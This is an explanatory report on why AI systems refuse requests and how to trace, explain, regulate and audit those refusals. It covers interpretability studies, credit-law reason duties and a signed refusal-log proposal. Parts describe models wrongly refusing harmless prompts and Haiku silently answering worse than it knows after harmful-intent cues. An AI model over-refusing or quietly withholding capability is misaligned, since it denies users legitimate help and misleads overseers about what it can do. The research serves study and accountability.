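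The "can't answer" signal is also an imperfect guide to whether information is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because Haiku recognised his name. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, it declined to answer. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, Haiku invented a work called "The Batson Principle".

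These features seem to track whether the name is familiar more closely than whether the model has the requested fact. So the pharmacy's assistant might decline a question about a new pill because the name is rare, even if the dose was in its training data. A developer who saw strong "can't answer" features would still need to test whether the model had the information, as Casademunt and colleagues did with the censored models.

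### A different route for harmful requests

Haiku also refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, though it would advertise either one alone. The graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* starts with features for the two chemicals, which activate features for the danger of mixing them. Those activate a general "harmful request" group, then a group for refusing, and finally features for the "I" in Haiku's usual "I apologize".

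When the researchers suppressed the features for the specific danger, the rest of the chain weakened and Haiku wrote the advertisement, though it added a warning later. When they suppressed only the "harmful request" features, Haiku instead wrote a safety notice about the two chemicals. Recognizing the danger and deciding to refuse therefore seem to be separate steps.

Haiku's refusals about Batkin and about bleach can open with the same apology, but the graphs trace them to different features. This difference is the best evidence that someone with the weights could recover a cause that can't be seen in the text. If the pharmacy's assistant replied "I don't have information on that", a similar graph might show whether an unfamiliar name or an apparent danger caused the reply.

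Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The prompts covered poetry, arithmetic and medical diagnosis as well as refusals, so the rate for refusals alone could be higher or lower. The graphs also don't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. In one example, Haiku began to answer a harmful request and refused only in the next sentence, and the graph could not show why it hadn't refused sooner.

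Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applies similar methods to information that Haiku withholds without saying so. Haiku answered 129 two-option questions correctly every time. When a statement of harmful intent preceded each question, Haiku's accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Yet in about 93% of cases, a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option. Weakening a feature linked to refusals that offer an alternative raised accuracy to 93%. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

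Someone who saw only Haiku's answers after the harmful statements could easily think it didn't know the material. An outsider could correct this mistake by deleting the statement and asking again, so the internal signal would be more useful when nobody knows which part of the prompt to delete.

### Refusing or making something up

Small models often invent an answer when they lack the facts. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested whether activations just before the first word of a reply show if the model will invent an answer or refuse.

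The test set, ConfabQA, has 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts, 153 are about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and 488 are about events after the models' training ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147. Qwen also graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 graded a sample of 30 and agreed with every grade.

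The probe had to separate the refusals from the wrong answers. Kazei compared it with four simple classifiers that used only information about the question, such as its words, length and subject. The probe beat the best of them by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B. These margins suggest that the activations hold information about the coming refusal that is hard to get from the question. A stronger classifier, such as another language model given the question, might have narrowed the gap.

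On Llama 3.2 3B the margin was only 2.2 points, less than the normal variation between test runs. But Llama refused 475 of the 487 recent questions that it failed to answer correctly, so the probe had only 12 invented answers to compare with the refusals. Always predicting a refusal would have been right on 97.5% of those questions. On two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, a probe for Llama's refusals beat the prompt-based classifiers by 18 to 25 points. The small margin therefore probably has more to do with ConfabQA than with Llama.

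The probe mostly detected the wording of Qwen's refusals. Nearly all of them began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the probe's weights corresponded most closely to the word "as". When Kazei pushed the activations towards refusal on 30 questions that Qwen had got wrong, almost all the replies opened with refusal phrases, but only about 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Supplying the opening words without changing the activations had about the same effect.

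The strongest push in the other direction, tried on 30 questions that Qwen had refused, produced 23 wrong answers and at most two correct ones. If Qwen had been withholding the facts, more of the answers should have been correct, as they were when the censored models stopped withholding. This is some evidence that Qwen lacked the information, which one would also expect because all 147 refusals concerned events after its training.

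Haiku seems to decline by default, while Qwen seems to answer unless a cue, such as a recent date, triggers a refusal. An explanation of why one model refuses a question may therefore be wrong for another model that refuses the same question.

### Whether different refusals share a signal

If refusals from ignorance and refusals from safety training share an internal signal just before the first word, a probe for that signal could detect every refusal without revealing its cause. Kazei did not test whether the signal for refusals from ignorance is the same one that others have found for safety refusals.

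In a related experiment, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*) gave chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. They examined the models at two points in the prompt: the last token of the user's request and the end of the fixed markers that chat software adds after every request.

The researchers computed one average of the activations for harmful requests that the models refused and another for harmless requests that they answered, then compared the models' mistakes with each. Activations for wrongly refused harmless prompts were closer to the harmless average at the end of the request, but closer to the refusal average by the end of the markers. The models apparently represented these requests as safe but still refused them.

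To separate the two signals further, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The models had to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. Strengthening the harm signal changed the reply to a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No". This shows that the two signals have different effects, but it doesn't prove that the model's judgement of harm stayed the same when the refusal signal was strengthened, because that signal may have just made the word "No" more likely.

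An investigator can learn more about the cause from the harm signal than from the refusal signal. The harm signal differed more between categories of risk. It also correctly classified 100% of wrongly refused harmless prompts on Llama 2, 91.6% on Qwen2 and 78.5% on Llama 3. A developer could use it to find refusals that alarming words in harmless prompts had probably triggered.

But the signal describes the request, which can look harmful even when the refusal has another cause. The customer's question about a dangerous number of sleeping pills might give a high reading even if the assistant declined only because the leaflet was missing. A low reading would also be ambiguous, because a data gap, a mistaken reaction to a word and the pharmacy's ban on discussing doses could all produce one. The developer would still need a counterfactual test to identify the cause.

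These studies make it likely that different kinds of refusal begin with different signals and become more alike as the model prepares its opening words, though this inference combines results from different models and methods. To test it directly, researchers could train a probe on safety refusals and apply it to refusals about invented people, then do the reverse. The refusals would need the same opening words, or the probe might only detect differences in wording. The test should also include refusals caused by an operator's instruction, such as "Do not discuss dosage limits", because these don't involve ignorance and may not involve a judgement of harm.

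### How far to trust the attribution

Even a method that gives consistent results can pick out the wrong parts of a model. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that rank the rows in a model's tables of weights by importance. Each row produces one number in a layer's output.

In the first test, the researchers disabled the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important. If the ranking was right, the model should still have predicted text fairly well. They measured this with *perplexity*, which rises as predictions get worse. They also checked whether each method ranked the rows similarly when it used 8 sample texts instead of 128. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

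| Ranking method | Agreement between rankings (1 = same order) | Perplexity after disabling "unimportant" rows |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda (weights and activations) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP and IG combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The two most consistent methods did by far the most damage because they reliably ranked important rows as unimportant. A developer who repeated the analysis and got the same answer could still be wrong.

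In the second test, the researchers used LRP and IG separately to select rows by comparing harmful requests with matched harmless ones, then checked whether disabling those rows made the model refuse more often. Llama-3.1-8B refused 93% of a set of crime-related requests when the rows selected with LRP were disabled, compared with 26% on average when the same number of random rows were disabled in each layer.

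Yet only 3–6% of the rows chosen by LRP or IG were chosen by both, and each method's rows could produce refusals. IG worked better than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on two small Llama models, but the methods split the comparisons evenly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

Eswar and colleagues say that their test shows which rows are enough to produce refusals, not which are necessary. Similarly, Kazei found that changing activations in any of three quite different directions produced refusal openings. Showing that a component can cause refusals therefore does not show that it caused a particular one. An investigator would need to run a counterfactual test on the refused request itself to show that.

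The evidence was weakest for subjects like the pharmacy's. To make Llama-3.1-8B refuse most medical requests, the researchers had to disable about 10% of the rows, and the model could no longer solve the maths problems in a standard test. That much damage makes it hard to attribute the refusals to a specific mechanism.

### What would have to be stored

Activations normally disappear once the model has replied, so an investigator needs either a saved copy or a way to recompute them. Kazei saved 29 lists of 2,048 numbers for each question, covering every layer at the last token of the prompt. At two bytes per number, that is about 119 kilobytes per question, or 119 gigabytes for a million questions.

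But most of these methods need more than one token position. Comparing harm with refusal takes two, and tracing a graph takes all of them. Saving every position in a 1,000-token prompt would take about 119 megabytes even with this very small model, and a commercial model could need many times more.

Recalculating activations takes much less storage than saving them, because the developer only needs to save the text, at about four kilobytes per thousand tokens. The weights and the text determine the activations, apart from small differences between computers, so the developer can run the saved prompt and reply through the same model again. The saved reply records which words were chosen, so the randomness in the original choice doesn't matter. The text must be exactly what the model received, including the system prompt, any retrieved documents and the markers that the chat software added.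 The developer must also have kept that version of the weights. If a guardrail blocked the question before it reached the model, there are no activations to recover.

A developer could instead log a few probe scores with each refusal, such as one for harm and one for an unfamiliar name. The scores would take almost no space, but an investigator would also need the probe's version and training examples. If the probe later proved unreliable, nobody could apply a better one to the old refusals unless the text had also been saved.

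The pharmacy's logs might hold the customer's question for years, but the pharmacy doesn't have Claude's weights. Anthropic has the weights, but for a model such as Fable 5 it deletes almost all traffic after 30 days. After that, the two companies could reconstruct the activations only if the pharmacy had logged the full prompt and was willing to share it, and if Anthropic still had the version of the model that refused.

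## Credit refusals and the legal duty to give reasons

In 1976, Congress gave people turned down by American lenders a legal right to know why, a right that the pharmacy's customer does not generally have when the assistant refuses her. This section covers refused applications for loans, credit cards or phone contracts rather than a chatbot's failure to answer a question. Scoring software often makes these decisions, so regulators and courts have had to work out what counts as an adequate reason for an automated refusal.

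### What an American lender must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. Under its rules on refusals, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can get them by asking within 60 days. The lender must give the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to cite its "internal standards or policies" or to say that she didn't score enough points.

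A chatbot's "My guidelines won't allow me" would fail this test. But the lender only has to name the factor that counted against the applicant, without explaining how or why it did. Under the CFPB's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender can write "length of residence" and leave the applicant to infer that she hasn't lived at her address for long enough. She learns which information led to the refusal, but not the rule the lender applied to it.

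The reasons must also describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes a sample form with 23 reasons and a box for "other". At least six of the reasons concern missing or unverified information: an incomplete application, no credit file, and references, employment, income or residence that the lender could not verify. Ticking the closest reason on the form is not enough, so a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

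Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender also can't give missing information as its reason for refusing credit if it had enough information to decide without it. If the missing information leaves the lender unable to decide, it may refuse the application as incomplete. The Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B, available on eCFR, also requires the lender to use "reasonable diligence" in obtaining the information it normally considers. Under similar rules, the pharmacy's assistant could not say "I don't have information on that" if it would have refused even with the leaflet.

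The commentary also covers decisions with several stages. Lenders that automatically refuse certain applicants, such as minors or people who have declared bankruptcy, must name the factor that triggered the refusal. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to explain that a name was on its list. Other lenders score an application and then have an employee review it. Their reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed, even if the other stage considered the same factors. If the score falls in a middle band and the employee then refuses, the reasons must come from both stages. A chatbot operator under such a rule would need to know whether its guardrail or its model had refused.

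### One applicant with two principal reasons

Many lenders use a *scorecard*, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The CFPB's commentary describes two methods for choosing the principal reasons for a refusal from a scorecard. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. The first uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants.

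Suppose a lender's pass mark is 100 points and an applicant scores 85. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Her shortfall | Average for all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified income | 5 | 25 | 20 | 27 | 22 |
| Payment record | 20 | 32 | 12 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of employment | 28 | 20 | None | 22 | None |
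| Savings | 32 | 25 | None | 26 | None |
| Total | 85 | 102 | | 125 | |

She received only 5 points for income because the lender could not verify it. Under the first method, her largest shortfall is in verified income, so the main reason is a data gap. Under the second, her largest shortfall is in her payment record. The results differ because applicants who barely pass also tend to have poor payment records, so hers looks fairly ordinary compared with theirs but bad compared with the average for everyone.

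The two reasons would lead her to do different things. If she thinks the problem is her income, she might send the lender her payslips and apply again next week. If she thinks it is her payment record, she might spend a year paying her bills on time before applying again.

Both reasons are causes of the refusal, because a large enough change in either factor would have reversed it. She needed 15 more points. Her total would have been 105 if the lender had verified an income worth 25 points, or exactly 100 if her payment record had been worth 35. Nothing else in the scorecard could show which was the "true" reason. The first method explains why she failed when similar applicants just passed, and the second explains how she differs from a typical applicant.

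The lender could avoid most of the problem by giving both reasons. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, so a lender that named only one might be breaking the rule. But both methods only rank the factors, without a cut-off for which are principal. The commentary doesn't require a particular number either, although it states that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender can use either method, or another with similar results, and the commentary doesn't require it to tell the applicant which one it used.

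This is close to the easiest case for finding the cause of an automated refusal, because anyone with the scorecard and the applicant's points can calculate the result of every possible change. Rastogi, by contrast, had to rerun a model to see whether a missing fact mattered. Yet even with complete information, there are two good answers to why the lender refused the applicant.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

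In a more complex model, the effect of one factor may depend on all the others, so the lender may have no fixed number of points to compare with an average. CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law, concludes that a lender may not use such a model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It adds that a lender can't use its failure to understand its own model as a defence.

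The circular also warned about software that generates an explanation after the model has made its decision. Such explanations only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check their accuracy, which may not be possible with some models. This is again the problem of faithfulness, and a lender that gives an applicant an unfaithful explanation could break the law.

The bureau's second circular, released in September 2023 and officially published the following year as CFPB (2024), dealt with reasons that are roughly right but too vague. If a model refuses an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believed that people in her profession would earn less. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would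 likely have to specify something like the type of shop or the goods. The circular cites a 2008 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, which accused the lender CompuCredit of limiting people's credit partly because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

Neither circular is in force today, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 67 guidance documents that the bureau withdrew that day (NCLC, 2025).

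The withdrawal did not end the duty to give reasons. The bureau's circulars were policy statements and imposed no legal requirements. Regulation B itself requires specific reasons, and the warning against ticking the closest reason is in its appendix. In April 2026 the bureau made major changes to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* reports that the changes left the section on refusals untouched. The bureau's website still carried the same commentary on that section in late August.

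The bureau has withdrawn its explicit position that an opaque model is no excuse for failing to give reasons, so a lender with such a model probably has less to fear from the bureau now. A court could still reach the same conclusion, because the rule on reasons has no exception for complicated technology. NCLC has also advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in litigation.

### The refused phone contract in Austria

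The EU's GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The European Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22).

A mobile phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman known in the judgment as CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic behind the assessment. The firm challenged the order, arguing that the logic was a trade secret.

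In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the firm's explanation was inadequate. The firm had told CK her score and vaguely described how it had combined some of her socio-demographic data, but she couldn't tell how it had arrived at the score. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it thought the firm had already done enough, although the firm had not told her anything more. CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges asked the European court what a proper explanation would have to contain.

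The European court decided that the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, partly because people need to understand an automated decision to contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But the court thought it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

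This would mean reporting the result of a counterfactual test. The American lender in the invented example could write, "If we had been able to verify an income worth 20 points on our scorecard, we would have approved your loan." That is more useful than "unable to verify income", because it tells the applicant that solving this one problem would be enough to get the loan. But the lender could write an equally true sentence about her payment record, so it would still have to choose one reason or include both.

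The firm can't refuse to explain just by invoking trade secrets. If it believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against CK's and decides how much she can see. Austrian law generally denied people access if it would endanger a business secret, and the European court ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance by law.

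Unlike the pharmacy example, this procedure includes an outsider who can inspect the system without making its workings public. An authority with the scoring method could check whether an explanation is true, whereas CK can judge only whether it makes sense. The procedure is slow, though. In CK's dispute over a €10 phone contract, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the European court's judgment.

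### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

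The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. Software for detecting financial fraud doesn't count as credit assessment, and Article 86 doesn't cover systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply.

Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR right may miss. The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case, the European court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company relies heavily on the score. But if a bank employee considers an AI system's score along with other evidence and then refuses a loan, the GDPR right might not apply, because a person made a real decision. Article 86 could still require the bank to explain the system's role.

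The duty in Article 86 falls on the organisation that made the decision, so someone in CK's position could ask the phone company instead of the scoring firm. This may be more convenient, but the phone company might know only the score, so its explanation could be accurate about its own decision and still leave out why the score was low. The right to an explanation applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, and EU or national law can make exceptions.

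It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on a literal reading it may have kept its original date. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so a bank that received a request before December 2027 could argue that its system did not yet count as high-risk.

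### Which of these duties apply to chatbots

None of these laws would normally give the pharmacy's customer a right to an explanation. Regulation B covers only credit. The GDPR right and Article 86 both require a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and refusing to answer a question about a sleeping pill would rarely qualify. A pharmacy's question-answering assistant is also not among the AI Act's listed uses.

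A chatbot could trigger the American duty to give reasons if it dealt with customers on a lender's behalf. The CFPB's commentary distinguishes between inquiries and applications. If a bank's assistant tells a customer what loans she could qualify for and how to apply, it is answering an inquiry. If the bank evaluates her information, decides that it would not approve her and tells her so, it has treated her request as an application and must give her a notice with reasons. In the commentary's example, a lender that tells a customer it would not approve a mortgage because of her bankruptcy has denied her credit. The passage makes no distinction between an employee and a chatbot delivering the message. The chat reply would rarely be enough by itself, because the notice must also include the lender's address and a statement about discrimination.

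If the assistant replied "I can't discuss whether you would qualify", it would not have evaluated anything, so the bank would probably owe the customer no reasons. If it checked her finances and told her no, the bank would be legally required to explain why. This gives banks a perverse incentive to have their assistants refuse to discuss the subject. A cautious bank might well do so, and its customers would get more refusals that nobody has to explain.

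The same distinction applies in Europe. If an assistant accepted or rejected phone contracts without any human involvement, it would be making the kind of decision that CK challenged, and the company would have to explain the logic behind it. Merely declining to discuss contracts would probably not count as such a decision.

The GDPR also has a broader right of access, which applies even when there was no automated decision. People can ask a company for a copy of their personal data and ask what the company uses it for. Guido Scorza, the Italian data protection official whose name ChatGPT would not write, could presumably use this right to ask whether OpenAI kept his name on a list and what the list was for. Even if the answer were only "to protect your privacy", it would tell him something he couldn't learn by testing ChatGPT.

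## Refusal logs that outsiders can check

If OpenAI showed Guido Scorza its records about his name, he would have to trust that they were complete and that nobody had edited them after he asked. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a log that would require less trust. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is a framework for publishing signed records that outsiders can verify. An AI company would sign a record of every request and every refusal and register these records with an outside service, so that outsiders could detect later changes.

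The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its only author is Tokachi Kamimura of the VeritasChain Standards Organization in Japan, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The latest version, revision 04 of 24 October 2026, keeps the fields and rules of August's revision 03 but makes more modest claims for them. It reports no known implementations outside Kamimura's organisation, which has published a prototype.

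Kamimura revised *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT Transparency Logs* in January 2026 in response to a scandal over Grok, xAI's AI system. According to the revision, Grok produced about 4.4 million images in nine days. Kamimura cites an outside analysis in which at least 41% of the images were sexualised and 2% showed minors, which would be about 1.8 million and 88,000 images. xAI maintained that its moderation was working, but Kamimura argues that regulators could not check this independently.

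### Hashes, signatures and receipts

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text or file. SHA-256, the weakest method the draft allows, turns any input into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate the input from the hash, although someone can guess the input and check whether its hash matches.

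An operator creates a *digital signature* for a record using a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature was made with the operator's key and that the record hasn't changed since. But the operator could still sign a different version later and throw the original away.

An *append-only log* makes that harder. The operator sends each signed record to a *transparency service*, which adds it to a log and should never remove or change it. In a common design, the service hashes every record, then combines the hashes in pairs until one hash represents the whole log. Changing any record would change this final hash. The service returns a *receipt*, which proves the record is in the log. In a log of 1,024 records, the receipt needs only ten other hashes to connect one record to the final hash.

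A dishonest service could show one log to the operator and another to a regulator. Kamimura suggests that auditors compare the final hashes they have received, or that operators register each record with several services. The scheme offers no protection if the operator and the service collude.

### One request and its two records

Suppose the online pharmacy adopts the scheme, and a customer asks how many of the new sleeping pills would be dangerous. The pharmacy's system must create an ATTEMPT record before any safety check begins. The record contains an identifier, the time, the system's name, the type of input and a hash of the question. It can also identify the model and the content policy. The pharmacy signs the record, registers it and keeps the receipt.

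The guardrail then blocks the question, and the system creates a DENY record with the attempt's identifier. The system would have created a GENERATE record if the assistant had answered, or an ERROR record if something had broken. The pharmacy signs and registers the outcome too.

An auditor checks the signatures and receipts of both records, confirms that the identifiers match, and makes sure that the outcome isn't dated earlier than the attempt. She also checks the log as a whole, using a rule that Kamimura calls the *completeness invariant*:

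attempts = denials + generations + errors

Each attempt must have exactly one outcome, and each outcome must belong to exactly one attempt. The transparency service doesn't check this, so the auditor has to.

The pharmacy has to register each attempt before the safety check, because otherwise it could leave out any request whose result looked bad. Once an attempt is registered, outsiders can see if its outcome is missing.

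### A missing outcome among 1,000 attempts

Suppose one day's log has 1,000 attempts, 940 generations, 45 denials and 14 errors. The outcomes add up to 999, so one is missing. The auditor matches identifiers and finds an attempt from 14:03 with no outcome. A human reviewer may still be considering the request, the server may have crashed before it recorded the outcome, or the pharmacy may be hiding what happened. The log doesn't show which explanation is right, but the auditor knows what request to ask about. If the pharmacy supplies the missing record, its position in the log will show that it arrived late.

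Equal totals don't prove that the log is sound, because the totals still match if one attempt has two outcomes and another has none. The auditor should also count the records herself. Kamimura's January version included a sample summary, marked as having passed the check, with 145,000 attempts and 145,000 outcomes. That makes 290,000 records, but the summary listed only 150,000 events. This is presumably a slip in an invented example, but an auditor who relied on an operator's summary could miss a similar error in a real one.

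The pharmacy could also delete an attempt together with its outcome. The log would then have 999 attempts and 999 outcomes and pass the check, as Kamimura acknowledged in the October version. If the pharmacy had already registered both records, the auditor could find the deletion by comparing the pharmacy's copy with the transparency service's log. But the draft's basic set-up has operators register records only once a day, so the pharmacy could delete a pair before registering it and leave no trace in the service's log.

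Checking the log cannot reveal a request that the pharmacy never recorded. Kamimura says the scheme makes logged refusals auditable but doesn't prove that the system generated no unlogged outputs. Hardware that attests to which software is running could help, but Kamimura notes that it wouldn't prove that every request was logged either.

A researcher with access to the log could get some evidence of whether it is complete by sending test questions and looking for their hashes. If the pharmacy left out 1% of requests at random, a researcher who sent 300 test questions would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But a company with something to hide would choose which requests to omit. If it left out only requests for sexualised images, the researcher could not detect this with harmless test questions, however many they sent.

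The customer could check her own question in a similar way if she had proof that the pharmacy had refused it. Kamimura's January version included a "refusal receipt" that an operator could give to users, but the current version does not.

### Whether the denial record identifies the cause

The DENY record has nine defined fields.

| Field | Required | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `event-type` | Yes | "DENY" |
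| `event-id` | Yes | Identifier of this record |
| `timestamp` | Yes | Time of the refusal |
| `issuer` | Yes | The AI system that created the record |
| `attempt-id` | Yes | Identifier of the refused attempt |
| `risk-category` | No | Type of policy violation |
| `risk-score` | No | Confidence, from 0 to 1 |
| `refusal-reason` | No | Explanation in words |
| `human-override` | No | Whether a human reviewer was involved |

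Every field about the cause of a refusal is optional, so a valid record may show only that the system refused a particular request at a particular time. This was deliberate; in the January version, Kamimura described the mechanism as "agnostic to the reasons for refusal decisions".

The format can distinguish a system error from a policy refusal because errors have their own record type, but only if the operator's software classifies the event correctly. If the pharmacy's search fails and returns an empty list with a success code, the software won't detect the failure.

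A policy refusal would appear as a DENY record, ideally with a risk category. Kamimura suggests 11 categories, including terrorism, deepfakes and copyright violation, which mostly suit image generators. The pharmacy's ban on discussing doses would fall under "other" unless the pharmacy defined its own category. No field records whether the guardrail or the model refused, or whether the rule came from the pharmacy, the developer or the law. The January version had a field for the policy version, which would matter after a change like Anthropic's rewrite of its biology rules.

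The format has no obvious place for a data gap. If the model writes "I don't have information on that", the pharmacy could reasonably create a GENERATE record because the system generated text, and an auditor would then count the reply as a success. The pharmacy could also treat the reply as a decision to decline and create a DENY record, but all the suggested categories are policy violations. If a failed connection made the leaflet unavailable, an ERROR record would make sense. Two companies with different conventions could therefore report very different refusal rates for identical assistants.

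The model's own policy refusals cause a similar problem, because the pharmacy's software would have to detect them before it could record them as denials.

The rule of one outcome per attempt can also hide a refusal. Suppose Claude Fable 5's classifier declines a question and Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. If the operator logs this as one attempt, the only outcome is GENERATE, and the log omits the classifier's refusal. The operator could avoid this by recording a separate attempt for each model.

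Operators can add their own fields, so the pharmacy could record which component refused, what its search returned and why the search left out any documents. An auditor could then distinguish most of the causes. But the draft doesn't require these fields, and other companies might define them differently or leave them out.

Even complete refusal records would have been of limited help with Grok. Counts of denials and generations would have shown how often it refused, but not how often it should have. The GENERATE record has no field for what an image shows. It has an optional hash of the output, which an investigator could use to match an image found online to the request that produced it. The match would fail if anyone had resized or edited the file, because any change would alter the hash.

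### What a signature proves

A signed reason can still be false. According to Kamimura, a record establishes that "a refusal was claimed and when, not that the refusal was correct". If the system signs the reason "No relevant document found" after the pharmacy manager has removed the leaflet, the signature proves only that the system recorded this reason. A reason written by a language model could be as unfaithful as any other explanation from a model.

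The signature is also weak evidence of when the refusal happened, because the pharmacy's system supplies the time. The receipt is better evidence, since it shows that the record existed by the time the service registered it. The pharmacy has little opportunity to invent a reason after a refusal if it registers records within seconds, but it has hours to do so if it registers them once a day.

The log is most useful if the pharmacy later changes its explanation. Suppose the March record gives the reason as "No relevant document found", but in June the pharmacy tells a regulator that it blocked the question for safety. The regulator can see the contradiction and ask about it. With an ordinary log, someone at the pharmacy could have changed the March entry to match the June explanation.

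A counterfactual test could show which explanation is true, but the regulator would need the question to run it, and the signed record contains only the question's hash.

### The cost of keeping refused prompts

Refused prompts are unusually sensitive. A question about how many sleeping pills are dangerous may come from someone who is thinking about suicide, and a request for a sexualised image may name a real person. If an operator kept every refused prompt, a leak could do serious harm.

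To keep the prompt's text out of the log, Kamimura's draft requires operators to store a hash of it instead. The stated reason for a refusal should not quote the prompt either. Operators can also replace the user's identity with a hash, and the draft recommends storing the list that links hashes to people separately, with restricted access.

Hashing protects long, unusual prompts much better than short, common ones. Someone with a copy of the log could use an ordinary computer to hash a million likely questions and check for matches within seconds. Kamimura recommends restricting access to the log, limiting the number of queries and deleting old records, but the first two won't help once someone has a copy.

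The January version also discussed *salting*, which adds a random value to each prompt before hashing. If the value is secret, an attacker can't prepare the list of guesses. But an auditor also needs the value to check a prompt against its hash, so somebody has to decide who may have it.

The bigger drawback of hashing is that the auditor can't judge the refusals. Suppose the pharmacy refuses 45 harmless questions about opening hours and records all of them as promoting self-harm. The signatures, receipts and totals would still be correct. The auditor couldn't even tell that the questions were about the same subject, because two wordings of a question have unrelated hashes.

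One compromise would be to keep the text briefly in a separate store with strict access controls. An auditor could sample refused prompts, check them against the signed hashes and run counterfactual tests on them. The January version would allow this because it forbade readable prompts only in the signed records. The current version says that the original "MUST NOT be stored", but this wording is in the definition of a log field, so the ban probably also applies only to the signed records. The auditor would also need the system prompt and any documents that the search returned, and the draft doesn't specify whether the hash covers those.

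### Logging duties in the EU

No law requires a company to adopt Kamimura's scheme, but the EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring software. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), the logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after release, and let the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require the logs to be kept for at least six months.

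For most systems, the EU AI Act doesn't prescribe which fields the logs must contain. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is an exception. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German electrical engineering association VDE, its logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

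None of these articles explicitly requires a company to record the reason for a refusal. One lender might decide that wrongful refusals are a risk and log the reasons for its refusals to help monitor that risk, but another could probably comply by recording only each application and its result. Under Article 86, a lender might have to explain a refusal to the applicant, which would be easier if it had recorded the reason.

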